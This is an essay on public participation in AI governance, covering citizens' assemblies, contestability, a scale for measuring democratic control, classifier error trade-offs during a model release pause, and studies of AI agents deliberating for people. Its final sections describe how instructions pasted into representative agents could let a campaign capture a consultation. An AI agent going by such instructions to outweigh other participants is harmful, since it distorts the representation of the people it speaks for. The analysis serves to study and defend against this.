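The usual objection is that political institutions are too slow. Amodei has compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adds three objections: companies are closer to the facts, the risks cross borders, and some governments are not democratic themselves. A regulator with standing powers would avoid much of the delay, because it would not need a new law for each model. But its staff would still have to decide how much risk is too much, the kind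 of question that even Majone would leave to elected politicians.

### The case for a permanent assembly

A standing citizens' assembly could help politicians with that judgement, and it reduces the problem of time because its members would learn the subject once and meet at a few days' notice. They would promise confidentiality, as jurors do. Rose (2026) suggests in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the public should set values and priorities, while experts turn them into workable rules and handle matters that must stay secret, such as national security. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that the labs' own exercises cannot do this job, because the labs set the agenda and the results do not bind them. An assembly run by a public body would at least have an agenda independent of the labs.

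Supporters sometimes overstate the benefits of participation. Rose cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020, which Audrey Tang credits to reforms that included new digital tools. Taiwan's government also changed in those years, so the tools can explain at most part of the rise.

A permanent body also gives up some of the protection against lobbying that a lottery offers. A hundred named people who serve for two years would be much easier to lobby than 150 strangers who meet for a few weekends, and an AI company could afford to approach each of them, as lobbyists do with legislators. Short, overlapping terms would help, but the body would lose some of the expertise that made it worth having.

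### The case for letting people object

Cohen and Suzor think companies have focused too much on reaching agreement. A consensus can hide the fact that some people were left out, and a firm can keep awkward subjects off the agenda. They recommend contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it and get an answer from someone other than the person who made it.

The first is the capacity to organise. Most existing appeals are for individuals, such as a user whose post a platform has removed. Groups have more success when they can use several routes at once. Opponents defeated Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an automated system that pursued welfare recipients for debts, through complaints, a social media campaign, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission.

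Contestability also needs separated powers, so that someone who does not depend on the launch can delay it. A formal division of powers may not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back, and most of the board resigned. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board never gave clear reasons. They propose protecting internal auditors and safety officers from arbitrary dismissal and giving outside bodies overlapping powers of scrutiny.

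The remaining condition is independent information, which could come from outside audits, public incident reports or something like a freedom-of-information right. Anthropic publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that its staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

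One advantage of contestability over consultation is that it does not need a representative sample. One well-informed patients' group can expose a mistake that 1,000 randomly chosen people missed. But objections mostly arrive after a decision, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Well-funded firms may also be the best at objecting, and could delay a safety rule by challenging it. Cohen and Suzor accept that courts cannot intervene until somebody has set definite limits on deployment, so a right to challenge a release depends on those limits already being in place.

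### Measuring how much power changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for comparing such arrangements. As with the levels of automation for self-driving cars, each higher level transfers more control, in this case from a company or government to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
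| 1 | Advises when the company chooses to ask |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which stands unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically when some condition is met, such as the approach of a new model's launch, and binds |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's public constitution arguably belongs there too. Their scale is more exact than Arnstein's ladder about who can start a process and whether anyone can veto the result. It also treats the power of a process as separate from its quality. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. Facebook's old voting system would have come close to level 4 under its formal rules,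 since users' comments could trigger a binding vote. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess participation, public awareness, ability to bind and other qualities separately, and warn that giving more power to a poor process may lock in a bad decision.

They see a stronger case for handing over power when a decision burdens outsiders, when those people cannot opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. They also suggest that a company might put the release itself at level 2 and the rules for its model's behaviour at level 4.

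### A tool for each decision

The table applies the scale to the five decisions that "public input" may cover. The levels are a judgement about what the evidence now supports, and they differ from Ovadya and colleagues' suggestion about release.

| Decision | Best-fitting tool | When | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Survey or opinion mapping with a random sample, then discussion of the disputed points | At each revision of the rules | 2 |
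| Permitted uses | Forum drawn by lot, plus an appeal for people whom a rule harms | Before a rule changes and after complaints | 2 |
| Risk thresholds | Publicly run citizens' assembly that advises lawmakers | Long before a model reaches the threshold | 1 |
| Release of a given model | A regulator's check against the threshold, then public review | No consultation before release | 0, then 1 |
| Use in a public service | Local consultation or assembly, plus appeals | Before the body buys the system | 2 or 3 |

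Default behaviour is the easiest case because the rules are public, the company can reverse a mistake, and OpenAI has already shown that it can turn people's rankings into amendments. Level 2 would add a published list of grounds for rejecting an amendment, which Anthropic did not have for its public constitution.

Rules on permitted uses need more discussion, because a rule that suits most people may badly hurt a few. A forum on medical advice should include patients and nurses, whose experience a general survey would miss. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes a related body for personal data, a "consent assembly" chosen by lot. People now consent to the use of their data one click at a time, usually without reading the terms.

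If a legislature writes level 1 advice on risk thresholds into law, that law binds a lab more firmly than a level 2 promise by the lab itself, and it also binds the lab's competitors. Landemore and Tang's proposed global assembly could give similar advice to several governments at once.

There is little reason to consult the public on each release, because time is short, some of the evidence is secret, and a company that dislikes the answer can stop asking. If a threshold already reflects what the public will accept, most of the remaining work is measuring the model against it. But if a model has risks that nobody foresaw when lawmakers set the threshold, a regulator should hold it back and return to the assembly, which is slow but leaves the choice open.

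Public services are the closest match to the existing evidence, and they show that a consultation can come too late. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county had commissioned an ethical review and held six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an analysis of the official documents, finds that objections to the system's premise had no place in the process. The documents never treat it as an ethical question whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

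Residents could have asked that question before the county chose a supplier. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), participation in AI typically begins after others have set the objectives, and it rarely includes rights after deployment, such as audits or a way to contest results. A council can offer both of these rights by writing them into the contract.

### What Anthropic could have asked

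On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, did not yet meet the standard the company thought more capable models required. Eadicicco (2026) reported this correctly in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflated the pause with a separate decision, also in the essay, to delay training the next model until January.

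The public could not have told Anthropic whether its classifiers worked. METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which now have employee-like access, are better placed to find out. But the standard itself involves a choice between two kinds of mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 100 million requests a week and 1,000 of them are dangerous.

| Classifier setting | Dangerous requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
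|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 100,000 |
| Lenient: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000 | 50 | About 10,000 |

The strict setting stops 40 more dangerous requests but also refuses about 90,000 more harmless ones, perhaps from nurses asking about overdoses or engineers testing their own networks. Specialists can estimate how much harm those 40 requests would do, but they have no special authority to decide how much inconvenience to other people is worth accepting to prevent it. A well-briefed panel could decide that without knowing anything about a particular model.

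Anthropic could have put this question to several hundred people drawn by lot from the general population. A survey inside Claude would have missed people who never use it but could lose their savings or a hospital appointment to a cyberattack. The panel should have heard from doctors and security researchers as witnesses, because a strict classifier would block them most often. It would have had to report by, say, the summer, before Anthropic knew that its classifiers fell short. This would have been feasible if preparation had begun early in the year, since the discussion at Meta's 2023 forum took only a weekend.

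The same people could have met again for a day during the pause to consider whether vetted organisations such as hospitals should get the new models before everyone else. They would have needed to know the measured error rates, the types of misuse at issue, the likely harm from waiting, and the options Anthropic had already ruled out, but not the prompts that defeat the classifiers.

The possible effect on Anthropic's share price complicates this second meeting. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news, eleven days after the company listed. Amodei announced several things at once, so nobody can say how much the pause contributed. Even so, several hundred people with advance notice would have held information that traders would pay for, so Anthropic would have had to announce the pause before reconvening them. The earlier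 question, about a standard for future models, does not raise this problem.

Public consultation would probably not have changed the pause itself, since most Americans in recent polls already thought that AI was moving too fast, and holding back is consistent with that view. The harder test would come when a lab wanted to launch and its panel wanted to wait.

A company panel might also never have seen the most radical option, which is to stop or pause AI development. Amodei calls this "both infeasible and undesirable", but in Quinnipiac's poll 30 per cent had wanted companies to stop. A day after Amodei, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause research and development as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China. He could challenge Anthropic's decision only after the company announced it, and Anthropic had no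 duty to answer him.

### Software that speaks for people

If the public cannot see the evidence, perhaps AI agents that represent them can. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested agents that interview people and then deliberate for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, they asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

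In one version, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the policy alone. People were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves (7.6 out of 10), followed by having an agent speak for them (6.9) and leaving the policy to a single AI (6.1).

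Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each version, but the published effect sizes imply about 58 per cent when people compared the three versions directly, and 40 per cent for ratings during the discussions. The fairness result is stronger, since agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on that measure.

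The "direct" discussion contained only one human, so the study did not compare agents with a citizens' assembly. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly between that discussion and using an agent. Participants also had nothing at stake, so their ratings cannot show whether people would accept an agent's work on a decision that hurt them.

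Agents could be useful where information is confidential. A lab could let them read its test results on a closed system and release only their conclusion. Thousands of people could then have some representation without learning how to build a weapon or getting inside information they could trade on. Anthis and colleagues proposed this kind of use but did not test it. This use would also remove the main safeguard, people's ability to check what an agent said for them, because an agent could not explain a vote that relied on a secret test result.

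That check matters because agents may bring their own views. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, the opinions of agents working from a general profile of the user scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for agents that had interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but a large group of agents may express far fewer independent views than there are agents.

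Agents also create a new way to capture a consultation. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents gained influence when they were told to write more or cooperate less, and also when they stated exact numbers or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the other four models, and those built on Mistral Large had less.

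A campaign group could exploit this by sending its supporters instructions to paste into their agents. Each supporter would be real and would count once, so neither an identity check nor a lottery would detect the advantage. Four in five participants said they were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent a limited number of turns, but have not tested this.

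Organisers could also require everyone to use the same model, which would stop people with better software from gaining influence. But one company would then have built the agents representing every participant. If the consultation were about whether to release that company's next model, the organisers would need a supplier with no stake in the decision, but the firms that build the most capable agents are the ones whose releases are in question.
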